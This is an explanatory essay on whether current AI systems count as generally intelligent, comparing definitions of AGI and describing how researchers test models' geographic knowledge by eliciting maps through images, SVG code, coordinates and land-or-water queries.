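# Do current AI systems have general intelligence? Map drawing and other tests

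## What narrow and general intelligence mean

General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide range of different tasks. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) contrast it with narrow AI, which is built or trained for one kind of task. Until a few years ago, every AI system in practical use was plainly narrow. People now disagree about whether the systems behind products such as ChatGPT are general. Many of them base their case on a test in which they ask the system for something an ordinary educated person could produce, often a map, and look at the result. How much such a test can prove depends on what "general" means, and people use the word in several ways.

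The standard example of narrow AI, used in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. It could not play draughts or add up a bill. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a practical sign of narrowness is that a person usually has to reprogram the system when the task changes slightly.

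AlphaZero, a later game-playing program from the company DeepMind, was more versatile, mastering chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classes it as narrow, because it gained its skill by playing itself more than five million times, not by applying what it had learned in one game to another. A person who knows chess can use some of that knowledge when learning shogi.

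Language models do not fit this contrast. A language model is a neural network, a set of simple computing units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it to predict the next token, the unit of text it processes. A common word is often one token, while a rare one such as "Ouagadougou" may take several. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers repeat this on a vast amount of text, then train the model further to follow instructions. To produce an answer, software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

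The first and longest stage of that training has one objective, which is to predict what comes next in a text. This involves many more tasks than playing chess does, because people write about nearly everything. A network needs a fact of geography to predict what follows "The capital of Mongolia is", and some arithmetic to predict the last line of a worked sum. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, list defining words, retrieving facts, summarising, calculating, verbal reasoning and creative writing among the things such models do.

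The main dispute is over what this breadth amounts to. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes two camps. One cites GPT-4, an OpenAI model that solved unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, as evidence of general intelligence. The other follows the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that developers can give a system skills by using enough training data, without producing any general capacity to reason. If Chollet is right, a language model's breadth could come from a very large collection of narrow skills.

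### Breadth, level and learning

Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from confusing three properties. Breadth is the range of different tasks a system can do. Level is how well it does each one. Learning is its ability to pick up a task it could not do before.

Deep Blue had a very high level of skill but almost no breadth. A scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grades level and breadth separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cite its label for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". "Virtuoso" means performing as well as the top one per cent of skilled adults. The scheme has only two settings for breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five. They have a point, because there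 is no obvious place to draw a single line between playing one board game and doing everything a person can do.

Averaging a model's scores hides the difference between how many tasks it can do and how well it does them. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) defines generality as expected performance, which is the weighted mean of a model's scores from 0 to 1 on a set of tasks. If the tasks count equally, a model that does half of them perfectly and fails the rest gets 0.5, and so does a model that scores 0.5 on every task. Few people would call those two models equally general or use them for the same jobs. The result also depends on who chose the tasks and the weights.

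Learning is the hardest of these properties to observe from outside. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on robotics from Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that a system that succeeds at a task new to the evaluator may only be using a skill it already had. It also insists on measuring the resources used in learning. If one robot masters a grip after twenty attempts and another after twenty thousand, their final scores may be equal, but the first is a much better learner.

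A further question for language models, raised by *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), is whether prompting counts as learning. Suppose someone invents a card game and types the rules into a chat, and the model then plays a decent hand. It could not have played the game before, but its weights have not changed, and the rules will be gone in a new conversation unless some software saved them. *Physical AI* would call this episodic adaptation, a gain that solves the current problem but does not last. The monograph does not require a change in the weights for lasting learning, so saved notes could qualify if they improved later performance.

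Whether a system counts as general can depend on which of these properties we judge it by. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes both Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and Morris and colleagues, who look for human-level or better performance on a wide range of tasks. Two people could accept all of a model's test results and still disagree about whether it is general, because one judges how efficiently it learns and the other judges how many kinds of tasks it does and how well.

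### The general factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Statisticians can summarise this pattern in a single number per person, called the general factor or *g*. Krakauer says *g* typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

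The factor describes how abilities vary together across a population. It does not measure how many abilities people have or how strong they are. A group of people who all score poorly can show it as clearly as a group of professors. The factor also does not establish a cause. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity, which is very well supported, from the claim that a single mental capacity produces it, which psychologists still dispute.

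The correlation is what lets a teacher read something into one piece of work. A child who draws a good map of Africa from memory is a fair bet to be above average at other schoolwork too. It is tempting to make the same bet about a machine, and at first sight the figures encourage it:

| Study | Language models | Tests | Variation that one factor captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
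| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These are higher shares than psychologists find in people. But language models, unlike people, are products, and developers design each one to beat the last. Later models therefore do better than early ones on all kinds of tests, which by itself makes scores rise together. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Improvement over time therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, but the rest need not come from a common ability. It could also arise because the models train on overlapping collections of internet text and laboratories tune them against well-known tests.

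The tests may also be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets its 75 per cent figure partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. Scores on tests that differ more can be almost uncorrelated. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, though his sample included few models. He also found a weaker general factor among models released after September 2024, which he links to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning, but that comparison rests on only four models and is weak evidence.

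Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests covered reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but none tested spatial ability. We therefore can't infer from a strong general factor in those tests whether a model that writes good code will put Portugal on the correct side of Spain on a map, or whether a model that draws a good map can do anything else.

### Where the term AGI came from

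Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with general intelligence, usually at about the human level, though formal definitions differ. The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud cared about whether they could do this work and did not require them to be conscious.

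Researchers came up with the phrase again a few years later without knowing of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term became popular among computer scientists frustrated with the state of their field.

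Goertzel liked that the term echoed the psychologists' *g*, so it suggested both meanings of "general" from early on. He also conceded that "general" is a poor fit, since every real system will be better at some problems than others. This is also true of people, so requiring complete generality would rule them out. The practical question is how much breadth, at what level, is enough.

### What is behind the chat window

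People who test "an AI" usually test a chat product, which may combine a language model with an image generator, a model or part of a model that produces pictures from a description. The product also has a harness, the software that passes inputs to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A speaker at a World Science Festival panel described the harness as classical programming, such as loops, conditional rules and an interpreter that runs Python code. He credited such additions, more than larger models, with most of the progress of the last couple of years. Others would dispute the proportion, but harnesses certainly affect results. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why its author does not call OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra AGI, reports that scores on the same problems can differ by 37 percentage points depending on the interface.

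When a user types "draw a map of South America", the language model might write a short description and pass it to an image generator, which produces something like a map. It might instead write a program that plots coordinates from memory. If the harness allows it, the model might also download an accurate file of borders, in which case the drawing is almost entirely someone else's work. The user sees a picture each time and may not know which method produced it.

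### Why people choose maps

Even so, a map has advantages as a test. The facts are public, since any atlas shows the outline of Africa and the position of Nairobi. Errors are easy to see without statistics, and a schoolchild can mark the result, whereas checking a proof in advanced mathematics takes a specialist. Maps also test an ability that many test batteries neglect. Ilić and Gignac mention recognising countries by their shapes as an example of a spatial test of knowledge, and the twelve tests they analysed had no items of this kind.

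Map-drawing tests are a little harder to interpret than they look, though. Ordinary mapping software draws an accurate map of Africa and is as narrow as Deep Blue, so a good map is not by itself a sign of breadth. And when a chat product puts Nairobi in the sea, the language model may have produced wrong information about Kenya, or an image generator may have misplaced the label.

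## Choosing the definition to judge by

Whether misplacing Nairobi on a map counts against a system, and how heavily, depends on the definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts current definitions by what each counts, such as tasks performed, human work replaced or efficiency in learning. A judge should choose a definition before looking at the results, because afterwards it is easy to drift towards one that gives the hoped-for answer.

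### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company issued new principles in April 2026 that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), put less weight on AGI, but the charter's wording still stands.

To meet this definition, a system must do many kinds of work well without a person directing every step. Business Standard applied both requirements to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. On a test of automating office procedures with many steps, Astra scored 41.4 per cent. Business Standard interprets these figures as movement towards autonomy, which seems fair. But nobody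 can calculate from them what share of the economy's work Astra does better than people, and the charter requires more than half.

The definition has merits. In *Position*, the paper that introduced the Levels of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) credit it for focusing on what a system can do rather than how it does it, and for offering economic value as a possible yardstick. It also addresses the consequence many people care about most, the effect on their jobs.

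Economic value is an odd measure of intelligence, though. Morris and colleagues point out that creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price. A system can also displace a worker just by being cheaper. The definition leaves open whether to count work by tasks, occupations or wages, and the choice could change the answer. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021, but the company's charter does not exempt such work.

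A bad map drawn from memory is weak evidence against general intelligence under this definition, because almost nobody earns a living by drawing maps that way. A cartographer starts from survey data, and a system doing the same job could too. The evidence would be stronger if the system had the right data, still produced a bad map and sent it to a client without noticing the errors, because it would then have failed both at paid work and at working unsupervised.

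### Making money

Business people have also used much narrower financial tests. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether AI might be able to start a technology business and grow it to be worth $1 billion within five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang then remarked that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). In the same interview he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

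Such a test is easy to mark, and running a business requires many kinds of decisions. But a valuation also depends on luck and on what investors are excited about at the time. If ten thousand AI systems each founded a company, one might succeed without being any more capable than the others. Failing the test also doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since nearly all people would fail it.

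The other commercial definition comes from a contract. Kahn cites reporting by The Information that when Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, their agreement defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The companies needed a threshold because Microsoft's original deal, in 2019, covered the models OpenAI developed before AGI but not AGI itself. OpenAI was far below the threshold when Kahn wrote. It reportedly took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and burned through $8 billion in cash.

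It is unclear whether the threshold still applies. Tech Trenches, a newsletter, reports that under a deal amended in April 2026, OpenAI can no longer end its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft by reaching AGI. If that is right, the definition has lost at least that use, though it could survive elsewhere in the contract. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends on prices, costs and competitors. A system could stop counting as AGI because a rival cut its prices, even if its abilities hadn't changed. Drawing maps badly wouldn't affect a system's result on either commercial test unless the business sold maps.

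### Matching skilled adults on most tasks

The Levels of AGI grid grades level and breadth separately and does not take money into account. In the grid, "general" means capable of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues chose the examples in 2023 and have since renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional".

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
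|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

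Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of written English would include only literate people who are fluent in English. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may do far better on a few. They think "Competent AGI" is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Exceptional", two levels higher.

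I suspect many people who argue about AGI would find this grid closer to what they mean than the charter.

The definition's other advantage is that a system qualifies based on what it can do, even if the law or its owner prevents it from doing so.

The grid is unfinished. Morris and colleagues did not propose a set of tasks or fix the share a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but below 100 per cent, because people's abilities are uneven too. Until someone settles both, two judges can take the same scores and put the system on different rows. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up, acknowledges that existing measures do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Other researchers have tried to fill the gap by taking a well-educated adult as the standard and adapting psychological tests to machines.

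Maps are relevant here because Morris and colleagues list spatial reasoning among the abilities to test. They also write that to deny a system a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Read strictly, this might mean that one bad map is enough, but that is hard to reconcile with a pass mark below 100 per cent. It makes more sense to treat the map as one failed task among many.

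A model that puts Nairobi in the sea may not have failed the test. Plenty of adults draw a poor map of Africa from memory, and the model could still do better than most of them. Only a comparison with real people would settle whether it does. The judge would also have to decide whether the model or the people may use an atlas, because Morris and colleagues leave the use of tools open.

### Learning efficiently

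The definitions so far all credit a system for what it can do, regardless of how it came to do it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that this is a mistake for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and we can reasonably infer that they can learn other things. But programmers may have built the knowledge into a machine, or given it far more practice than any person could get. With unlimited amounts of either, Chollet writes, developers can give a system as much skill as they like. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence by itself, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

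Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it starts with into new skills. To measure it, one has to specify four things:

- the scope, or range of tasks under consideration;
- the priors, or knowledge the system had before it began learning;
- the experience it went through;
- the generalisation difficulty, roughly how far the tasks lie from anything it has already met.

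Suppose two models draw equally good maps of Africa. One was trained on thousands of files of African borders. The other was trained only on lists of neighbouring countries and some distances between cities, and had to work out the layout. Their maps get the same mark, but on Chollet's account the second model showed more intelligence, because it had less relevant data and had to generalise further from it.

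Chollet treats general intelligence as a spectrum with no pass mark. To compare machines with people, he wants tests that need only the knowledge people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He built a set of puzzles called ARC to meet this requirement. Drawing a map of a real country would not qualify, because it depends on facts that people have to learn.

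This approach addresses the worry that language models may have already seen the answers. But *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. Aguilera Briones suggests that a test built on this definition may measure skill at one class of puzzle. Efficiency is also hard to judge in practice, because we need to know what went into a model and companies seldom publish their training data in detail. Chollet himself grants that if you only want a particular job done, performance at that job is the right thing to measure.

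Under this definition, a single map is poor evidence either way, because its quality may reflect how many coordinates the model has memorised. A more informative test would be to correct the model's map of Africa, count how many corrections it needs, and then see whether its map of South America also improves.

### Whether anything is general

Chollet thinks people are general only in a limited sense, and he compares the mind with the body. A fit person can climb mountains, swim across lakes and play basketball, none of which human bodies evolved for, but could not survive on Venus. Our thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a flat surface, but much worse at finding the longest one.

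Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, went further and said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, adds that even the champion Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards, and that people can handle just a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

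In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat. But he argued that brains, and the large models behind current AI products, are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Hassabis also found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all.

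By the Turing-machine argument, an ordinary laptop would also be generally intelligent, because with unlimited time and memory it could run any program, including the best learning program anyone will ever write. Nobody calls a laptop generally intelligent on those grounds. The interesting question is what people can learn in one lifetime with the memory they have, which the argument doesn't address. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more persuasive because it concerns something people have done outside the tasks they evolved for.

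LeCun's argument has problems too. His chess example is about skill at one task rather than breadth. A machine that beats Carlsen shows that people are not the best possible chess players, but they may still be able to learn thousands of other things. The argument from all possible problems fails because most of those problems are arbitrary, like memorising a trillion random digits, and being unable to solve them is hardly a defect. Chollet makes a related point about the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which any two methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem gives all problems equal weight, but the ones that matter in our universe are not evenly spread across all the possible ones.

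LeCun is right that "general" means little until we specify the range of tasks. If the range is the non-physical tasks people do, then people cover much of it, and we can sensibly ask whether a machine does too. He and his co-authors would rather aim for systems that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people can't. This aim is attractive because it makes speed of learning the measure, but someone still has to decide what is important, which is no easier than deciding what is economically valuable.

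LeCun and Hassabis disagreed more about the concept of general intelligence than about current models. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 both men doubted that language models were a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" AGI. For LeCun, a bad map would reveal one more blind spot in a specialised system, and people have blind spots too. By Hassabis's criterion, a bad map would matter only if more data and time could not fix it.

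### Whether the term is too vague to use

A milder complaint is that AGI means too many things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August, Newsio (2025) reports, he was calling the term "not a super useful term" because companies and people define it differently. According to the news aggregator AInauten, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" days before Astra's release on 3 September 2026.

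At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang could still be right, but his company sells the chips used to train Astra, which is a good reason not to let him choose the test after seeing the result.

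Some researchers, including Johnson, whom Information Age quoted, do not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. That is a better reason to say we can't tell whether Astra is AGI than to say it isn't.

Aguilera Briones tried a more careful approach to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it under each family of definitions. Only a definition based on task performance could support the claim. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing workers, and the remaining measures did not support it. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results are no guide to Astra, but they do show that the claim can be judged once someone names the definition.

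### One system under each definition

Imagine a system called Cedar. It works unsupervised and outperforms people at jobs that account for 55 per cent of all wages but only 40 per cent of occupations. It matches the median skilled adult on 80 of a set of 100 non-physical tasks. Its failures include drawing maps from memory and retaining new skills. Given an unfamiliar game, it needs 5,000 rounds to play as well as a person does after 20. A company it founded was worth a billion dollars for one week, and Cedar's developers expect the system to earn them $4 billion in profit over its lifetime.

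| Definition | Deciding fact | Is Cedar AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | 55% of wages, 40% of occupations | Yes by wages, no by occupations |
| Fridman's question to Huang | A billion-dollar company, briefly | Yes |
| Reported Microsoft contract | $4 billion in expected profit | No |
| Levels of AGI | 80 tasks out of 100, without lasting learning | "Competent" if 80 is enough and lasting learning is optional, otherwise "Emerging" |
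| Chollet | 5,000 rounds against 20 | Low on the spectrum, with no yes or no |
| LeCun | Human intelligence is specialised too | The question makes no sense |

Suppose the developers give Cedar a file of borders and city coordinates, and its next map of Africa is perfect. If the judge allows the file, Cedar's score on the 100 tasks rises from 80 to 81. Every other entry in the table stays the same.

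## Getting a map out of a model

Cedar drew its perfect map of Africa from a file that somebody else had made. To test what a model can do from memory, a tester has to block its access to such files, usually by switching off web search and other tools. Even then, the result depends on elicitation, meaning everything the tester does to get an answer: the prompt, the output format, the tools and the number of attempts. There are four main ways to get a map out of a model.

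| Route | Example prompt | What draws the map |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | "Draw a map of Africa with national borders and label every capital." | An image generator |
| Drawing code | "From memory, write an SVG file that draws a map of Africa. Do not load any data." | A web browser, following the model's code |
| Coordinates | "List the latitude and longitude of about 50 points around the coast of Africa, going clockwise." | The tester's plotting script |
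| Point by point | "Is 4° south, 22° east on land or water? Answer in one word." | The tester's script, using thousands of separate answers |

### Pictures

Asking a model for a picture of a map takes the least effort, but the result is the hardest to interpret. An image generator learns from existing pictures, so it becomes good at producing images that look like maps, whether or not the borders are right. *Generative AI in Map-Making* (2025) tested a model that generates map tiles, the square pieces that make up a larger map. Even experienced cartographers struggled to pick out the synthetic tiles when they imitated the style of Swisstopo, Switzerland's national mapping agency. But participants in the same study complained that the shapes and the way they connected were incorrect or inconsistent.

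A picture therefore measures the whole product, which is fair if the question is whether a customer can get a usable map from it. It is a poor measure of the language model, which may have contributed very little to the drawing.

### Drawing code

SVG is a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes and their positions, so a language model can write an SVG file without an image generator. The model can also write a plotting script in a programming language such as Python. It places every line itself with either method, so a misplaced border is the model's error.

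The task tests drawing skill as well as geography, though. The model has to turn what it learned about places into positions on a page, keep neighbouring borders in line with each other and write valid code. One missing bracket can leave the page blank even if every position is right. A good drawing can also mislead, because many SVG maps are available online and a model might reproduce one from its training data.

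A script can also load ready-made borders in a few lines of code instead of using the model's memory. Loading data can also go wrong. Takshashila Institution's *The Illusion of AI Mapping Intelligence* (2026) warns that a model asked for a terrain map may write convincing code that names datasets or functions that don't exist, and may not check that the layers line up. The prompt should forbid outside data, and the tester should still read the code because a model may ignore the instruction.

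### Coordinates

A tester can avoid the drafting problem by asking the model only for coordinates and plotting them. Roberts, Das and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 in *GPT4GEO*, using text alone. They asked for about 50 points in clockwise order for the outlines of countries, rivers, lakes and continents. The plotted outlines were usually in about the right part of the world and somewhat resembled the real ones, but many had the wrong shape, with lines that crossed each other. The model consistently got Africa wrong. Its outline of Australia improved over six rounds of written feedback.

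*Charting New Territories* describes a follow-up with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepted images. The test began with a similar request for about 50 points. Instead of giving written feedback, the researchers then plotted the answer on a real map, showed GPT-4V the picture and asked for a corrected list. Later outlines were generally less accurate than earlier ones, even though the picture showed the errors.

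A likely reason is that GPT-4V was bad at reading maps. When the same researchers shaded countries on maps of Africa and asked for their names, GPT-4V got 19 out of 54 right. In the Australian experiment, a person had compared the outline with the real coast and described the faults, so part of the improvement was that person's work. Both models are now obsolete, but in any test where the tester helps between attempts, part of the improvement may be the tester's work.

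In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) drew the outline of France using city coordinates given by language models. They asked 29 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to locate the 1,000 most populous municipalities, with questions in English and French such as "What are the geographical coordinates of the city of La Rochelle?" A script extracted the coordinates from each reply and calculated their distance from the true location. To draw the outline, they took cities near the border and connected the predicted positions in order around the country.

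The lowest average error was 87 km, from a version of Mistral Small with 24 billion weights. France is about 1,000 km across, so an error of that size would distort the outline but leave it recognisable. An older Mistral model with 7 billion weights distorted the country much more, mainly because it had trouble producing negative numbers. Places west of the Greenwich meridian have negative longitudes, and without the minus sign they end up the same distance east of it. Brest, at the tip of Brittany, is at about 4.5° west, so losing the minus sign would move it some 660 km, to near Troyes in Champagne. Someone who saw only the outline might think the model didn't know where Brittany was, even though it could have had every digit right.

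The tester's software can also add errors. Some replies from models with 7 billion weights or fewer contained unusual characters, which made the script keep only the whole degrees of a coordinate. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, so this fault alone could move a city further than the best model's average error.

The results also depend on the version of the model. Among the larger models, versions trained only to predict text mostly placed the cities more accurately than versions further trained to follow instructions. Among models with fewer than 7 billion weights, only the instruction-trained versions gave usable answers. To get around this, Decoupes and Guille also trained probes, simple models that read coordinates from a network's internal activations. Compressing the weights to save memory also made the results worse. The version that places French cities most accurately may therefore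 not be the one that people chat with.

Coordinates are a fairly direct measure of what a model remembers about where named places are. They are a less direct measure of what it knows about shape, because the tester chooses the places and joins them up. A model could place two cities on the Breton coast exactly right, and the straight line between them could still cut off a peninsula.

### One point at a time

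The remaining route is to ask the model whether points on the globe are on land or water, so it doesn't have to produce a shape or even a number. In August 2025 a LessWrong user who goes by henry published *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?*, in which he did this with many language models and built a world map from each model's answers.

He spaced the points evenly by latitude and longitude, usually 2 degrees apart. Covering the whole globe at that spacing takes about 16,000 questions, and halving the spacing would take four times as many. Two degrees is about 220 km at the equator, so small islands can fall between the points. The points are closer together on the ground towards the poles, because the lines of longitude converge there.

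The prompt for each point began with "If this location is over land, say 'Land'", then gave the matching instruction for water, an instruction to add nothing else, and the coordinates. According to henry, the exact wording made little difference. He asked about each point separately, so a model could not use its earlier answers to keep the coastline consistent.

The colour of each pixel came from the model's probabilities for the next token. Some companies let users see the logarithms of these figures, called logprobs. He took the logprobs for "Land" and "Water" and applied a function called softmax, which turns them back into probabilities and rescales the pair so that they add up to 1:

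land score = P(Land) ÷ (P(Land) + P(Water))

If a model gives "Land" a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, with the other 0.2 spread over other words, the land score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. When a model splits "Land" into two tokens, "La" and "nd", the probability of "La" is enough. The score sets the pixel's colour on a scale from blue for water to green for land, so intermediate scores appear as shades in between. The score is more informative than the model's answer alone, because 0.51 and 0.99 would both count as "Land".

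Anthropic's interface did not supply logprobs, and neither did Google's for most Gemini models. In those cases henry usually asked the same question four times at temperature 1, where the software picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, and used the share of "Land" answers as the score. This is imprecise because four answers allow only five possible scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). A model that gives "Land" a probability of 0.9 will answer "Land" all four times in about two cases out of three, and the pixel will then look completely certain. Claude Opus was so expensive that he asked it only once per point, so its map has no intermediate shades. We shouldn't compare how confident two maps look if one used logprobs and the other used repeated sampling.

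### From all land to continents

The clearest series of maps in *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* comes from Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smallest, with 500 million weights, put land everywhere. A model three times that size vaguely concentrated land in the north-east and put little in the south-west. At 7 billion weights, rough versions of the Americas and Oceania had separated from Eurasia. Africa and South America became recognisable in the next map, and the edges got cleaner in later ones. One commenter thought the map from the largest model, with 72 billion weights, was mostly right except for an enormous Australia.

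Map quality depended on more than a model's size. A Qwen variant with extra training for programming drew a much worse map than the ordinary model built on the same base. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion weights, drew a worse map than the older Llama 3.1, with 70 billion. Some of the better maps were quite detailed. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, singled out the one from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows clear outlines of all the inhabited continents.

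The method also creates features of its own. One of the Qwen maps has a large cross made up of points whose latitude and longitude are the same number, such as 30° north, 30° east. Nothing on the Earth's surface has that pattern, so the numbers in the prompt must have influenced the answer in some way unrelated to geography. The same model would probably not have shown this fault in a drawing or a list of cities.

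### Would a drawing have been better?

Asking each model for an SVG map would have been much easier. henry decided against it because of a rule his school art teacher used to repeat, to draw what you see and not what you think you see. He expected a requested drawing to be a "caricature" with little connection to the model's geographical knowledge.

This idea has some merit. Many people can sketch the boot of Italy because they have seen it drawn so often, but couldn't say whether a given point was inside it. He did not test the idea, though, and a commenter beneath the post had evidence against it. In March 2023, the commenter had asked GPT-4 to draw individual countries with p5.js, a programming library for simple graphics. Some attempts failed, including a box-shaped Australia, but the commenter thought the drawings showed far more geographical knowledge than the land-or-water maps had.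 These were informal, unscored trials of a few countries, so they don't establish that code is generally the better way to get a map out of a model. They do give reason to doubt that a model's answers about single points show everything it can do.

Another commenter, Frederik Hytting Jorgensen, argued that such pictures underestimate models because a person who can draw the world from memory might still be unable to answer questions about latitude and longitude. Somebody replied that a person could do it by imagining a map, laying a grid over it and looking up the point. That works for people who have time to think, but the models were told to answer with only one word, so most of them couldn't work through such steps in writing.

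*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) gives a better idea of how much of the difficulty comes from the coordinates themselves. It tested 14 models without tools and without asking them to reason step by step. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 per cent at calculating the distance between two pairs of coordinates, so it could handle the numbers. But when asked which city lies at a given location, no model got more than 23 per cent right. The models were good at naming the country, and their wrong answers were often famous cities in the correct country or region.

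A point-by-point map from the same model could therefore look respectable if the tester asks for countries but hopeless if they ask for cities. Results also depend on whether the model is given names or coordinates. In 2023 Roberts and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of settlements and asked for coordinates, then did the reverse. Its coordinates were less accurate for smaller places, with the worst about 4,000 km off, but it did much worse in the other direction, getting most of the names wrong. The coordinate route starts from names and the point-by-point route starts from coordinates, so a model can do well by one and badly by the other.

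Another commenter suggested that the experiment had merely displayed patterns left over from training on large tables of coordinates on the internet, such as the GeoNames database. henry replied that the exact question was very unlikely to be in the training data. He also pointed to the mistakes of small models, whose maps have large, smooth, oval continents. If the models had memorised individual places, there should be spikes of land around cities, which appear often in text. He took the smooth shapes as a sign that the models had compressed the information and had some notion of distance.

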